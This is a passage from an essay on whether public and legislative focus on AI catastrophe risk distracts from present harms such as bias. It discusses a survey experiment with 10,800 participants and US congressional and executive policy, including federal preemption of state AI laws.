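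Besides the complaint about headlines, *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports the view among AI ethics researchers that work on extinction draws funding, talented students and policymakers away from harms that have already occurred. Some also suspect that the subject suits AI companies because they can discuss a future disaster without changing the products they sell today.

These critics mostly attacked predictions that AI would escape human control, so their argument does not fully apply to bioterrorism, where a person does the harm. But someone whose job application was rejected by a biased program could reasonably ask why senators spent 2024 on models that nobody had built yet.

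The usual reply is that governments can address both near and distant risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that good regulation has to deal with them together, and that separating them may waste effort. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the objection step by step, accepting that catastrophe may attract attention but denying that every hour spent on one risk must be taken from another. Biden's order, for instance, covered discrimination and fraud as well as pathogens.

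The best experimental evidence supports the reply as far as the public is concerned. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three studies with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI catastrophes, while others read about present harms, benefits, or nothing. The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. Every group worried more about these harms than about catastrophe.

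One contrary result came from the second study, where the catastrophe headlines lowered ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third study, so it was probably due to chance.

A survey respondent can be very worried about two things at once, but a Senate committee has limited time to divide between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore notes that the experiment does not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. A direct test would count hearings, staff and research grants for each kind of harm before and after 2023, and would have to allow for changes that had other causes.

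The Trump administration's policy illustrates that difficulty. Federal attention to discrimination by AI fell while work on biological and chemical threats continued, which looks like displacement. But Trump opposed the civil rights policy as ideology and would probably have ended it even without any concern about pathogens. In Congress, Cruz and Klobuchar led both the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the 2026 talks on catastrophic threats, so they worked on both a present harm and a possible one.

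The focus on catastrophe could still displace protections against present harms through a bargain over state powers. A broad override of state law, like the one in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, could remove those protections in exchange for federal rules on the most powerful models. Critics of the focus on catastrophe have more to fear from that bargain than from a bill that doesn't address bias.
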